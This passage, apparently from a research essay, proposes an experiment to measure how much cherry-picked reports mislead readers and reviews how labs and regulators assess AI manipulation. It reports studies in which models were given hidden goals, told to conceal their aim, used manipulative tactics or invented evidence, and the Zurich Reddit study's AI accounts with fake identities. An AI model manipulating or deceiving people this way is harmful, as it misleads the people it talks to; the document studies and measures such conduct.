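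The result would refute the claim for that kind of reader if the 95% confidence interval for the remaining error lay entirely below three points. An error between three and ten points would mean checking had left people somewhat misled but not overwhelmed. Other researchers might prefer different thresholds, but they should publish them before collecting data. The results could also differ between laypeople and trained readers. If only laypeople stayed misled, the remedy might be for them to consult someone who knows the subject.

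#### How many participants

A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

A study with 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² people per group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of three, that is 16 × (20/3)², or about 710 people per group. (The exact formula gives about 700.) If the true error were zero, a study of the same size would have about an 80% chance of ruling out an error of three points or more, meaning that the whole confidence interval would fall below three points.

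The complete design has 16 groups of 710 people, and half of the 11,360 participants would need specialist training, which is probably unrealistic. A first study could run only the two decisive groups, with 1,420 laypeople. At £12 an hour, the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their lay persuaders, four hours of each person's time would cost about £68,000 in total.

Testing whether a larger store makes the error worse requires more people, because researchers would be comparing one difference with another. Detecting a three-point change in the error takes about 1,420 people in each of four groups, or nearly 5,700 in total. Adjusting for each person's first rating would cut all these numbers by about half if first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.7.

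Adding participants cannot compensate for having too few claims. If 710 people all judged the same claim, the result might reflect something peculiar to its subject. If they were spread over 40 claims, each group would have about 18 people per claim, which is too few to estimate the effect for any single claim but enough to estimate the average effect across all 40.

### Objections

On a question of values, such as whether a strike was justified, the full record does not determine what everyone ought to believe. Researchers can still calculate the selection error in people's beliefs about the underlying facts, such as how many workers had lost pay. For the opinion itself, they can report how much readers of the selected reports differed from readers of the fair ones, without calling either position a mistake.

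Participants may also change their ratings because they think the researchers want them to. If that explained the results of persuasion experiments, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them should increase the effect. In *Just the Facts*, people who were told this lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the usual effect.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure made people harder to persuade. In July 2026, 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position on a political issue. Some of them first saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its aim. The two studies may disagree because the card was much more specific, or because conspiracy theories differ from policy issues. Neither result suggests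 that people were trying to please the researchers, though someone who learns that an AI will try to persuade them might guess that the researchers hope to see resistance.

The proposed experiment reduces this problem because the selected and fair reports look alike. Any wish to please the researchers should affect both groups about equally and mostly cancel out when they subtract one group's results from the other's. The researchers could also pay participants more for answers closer to the specialists' assessment of the pool, as Enke paid people for accurate estimates.

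Paying participants creates another problem, because people outside an experiment seldom read a whole report attentively, let alone spend four hours checking it. The field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot showed that an effect can be much smaller in ordinary use. If participants were still misled after four paid hours, ordinary readers would probably do worse. But if participants corrected the error, that would show only that people can correct it, not that they usually do.

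Language models could simulate participants at almost no cost, but their answers might not match people's. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated users behaved differently. Simulations are still useful for testing the software and finding badly worded questions. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants responded differently from those in the UK or the US, so results from one country may not hold in another.

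#### The ethics of misleading people

Any experiment of this kind deliberately leaves some people with a false impression. Researchers from the University of Zurich did this without users' consent on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. The accounts used invented identities, including claims of professional authority and personal trauma, and the AI inferred users' age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. Moderators and users learned of the experiment only after it ended.

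Researchers could ask for consent before the proposed experiment, because people asked to check a report must already know that it may be one-sided. Afterwards, every participant should see the specialists' summary of the whole pool, and the researchers should confirm that the false impression has gone. Costello and colleagues used corrective conversations in a similar way. People facing a real decision about a claim, such as patients choosing a drug, should not take part.

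If researchers correct a mistaken belief the same day, they cannot measure whether it would have lasted a month. One compromise is to delay the correction only for trivial claims and to tell participants beforehand that a later message will explain what the report left out.

### What developers and authorities measure

European rules mostly define harmful manipulation by its results. Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They say the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and falls under the same law, also focuses on harmful outcomes. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks,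 loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A selection error of ten points would seldom count as significant harm if it affected one reader, but it might if it affected millions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its main list of tracked dangers, which now covers three kinds of capability. Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the company's reason, that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, but Zvi was unconvinced. The earlier version rated persuasion as critical only if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, a far higher bar than cherry-picking would need to reach. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators.

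OpenAI again lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. That could change, since OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

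Another test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, not whether it succeeds. Costello and colleagues used its evaluator, a model that classifies whether the persuader in a conversation argued for its assigned side. The standard GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations when it was allowed to invent evidence. A similar test could measure how often models comply with requests for one-sided reports. It would have to distinguish reports that are openly labelled as one-sided from those presented as balanced.

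Google has published the most detailed approach. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the latest version listed in a July copy of Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk.

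Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on 10,101 people and describe in detail the method behind Google's manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro. They told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave another a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation, so it resembles a model under a truth constraint. A model judge checked the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, but did not check whether the model left out contrary evidence.

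The judge found at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% of replies from the second. Yet on public policy, the two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's beliefs or made them willing to sign a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. Something other than the eight tactics must therefore explain much of the persuasion. Selective use of arguments is one possibility, since both versions were instructed to argue for one side, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effects of clear explanations or the general appeal of a conversation.

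The control group's cards were also one-sided. For example, a participant read six cards that all favoured the same policy position. The odds ratios therefore show the effect of adding a conversation to a slanted selection, not the effect of the slant itself. Participants also could not leave the browser window to check anything during the policy task, because the researchers did not want them to discover that the charities were invented. The results therefore do not show whether checking would have protected people.

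The definitions don't make clear whether cherry-picking counts as manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, describes beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses. A report of selected true facts uses evidence but may not serve the reader's interest. The paper's own definition of manipulation is broader and includes misrepresenting information to get around a person's reasoning. This definition could cover cherry-picking, although cherry-picking is not one of the eight tactics the study measures.

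Google DeepMind has said it is releasing the study's materials, so other researchers could adapt them to measure the selection error. The supplements in the health task were fictional, so researchers could write a complete record of, say, 40 trials for each one and know exactly what every report left out. They could give one group a fair selection from that record and let another group search all of it. A false belief about a supplement that does not exist would also do little harm. However, nobody has expertise in fictional supplements, so testing trained readers would still require real claims.
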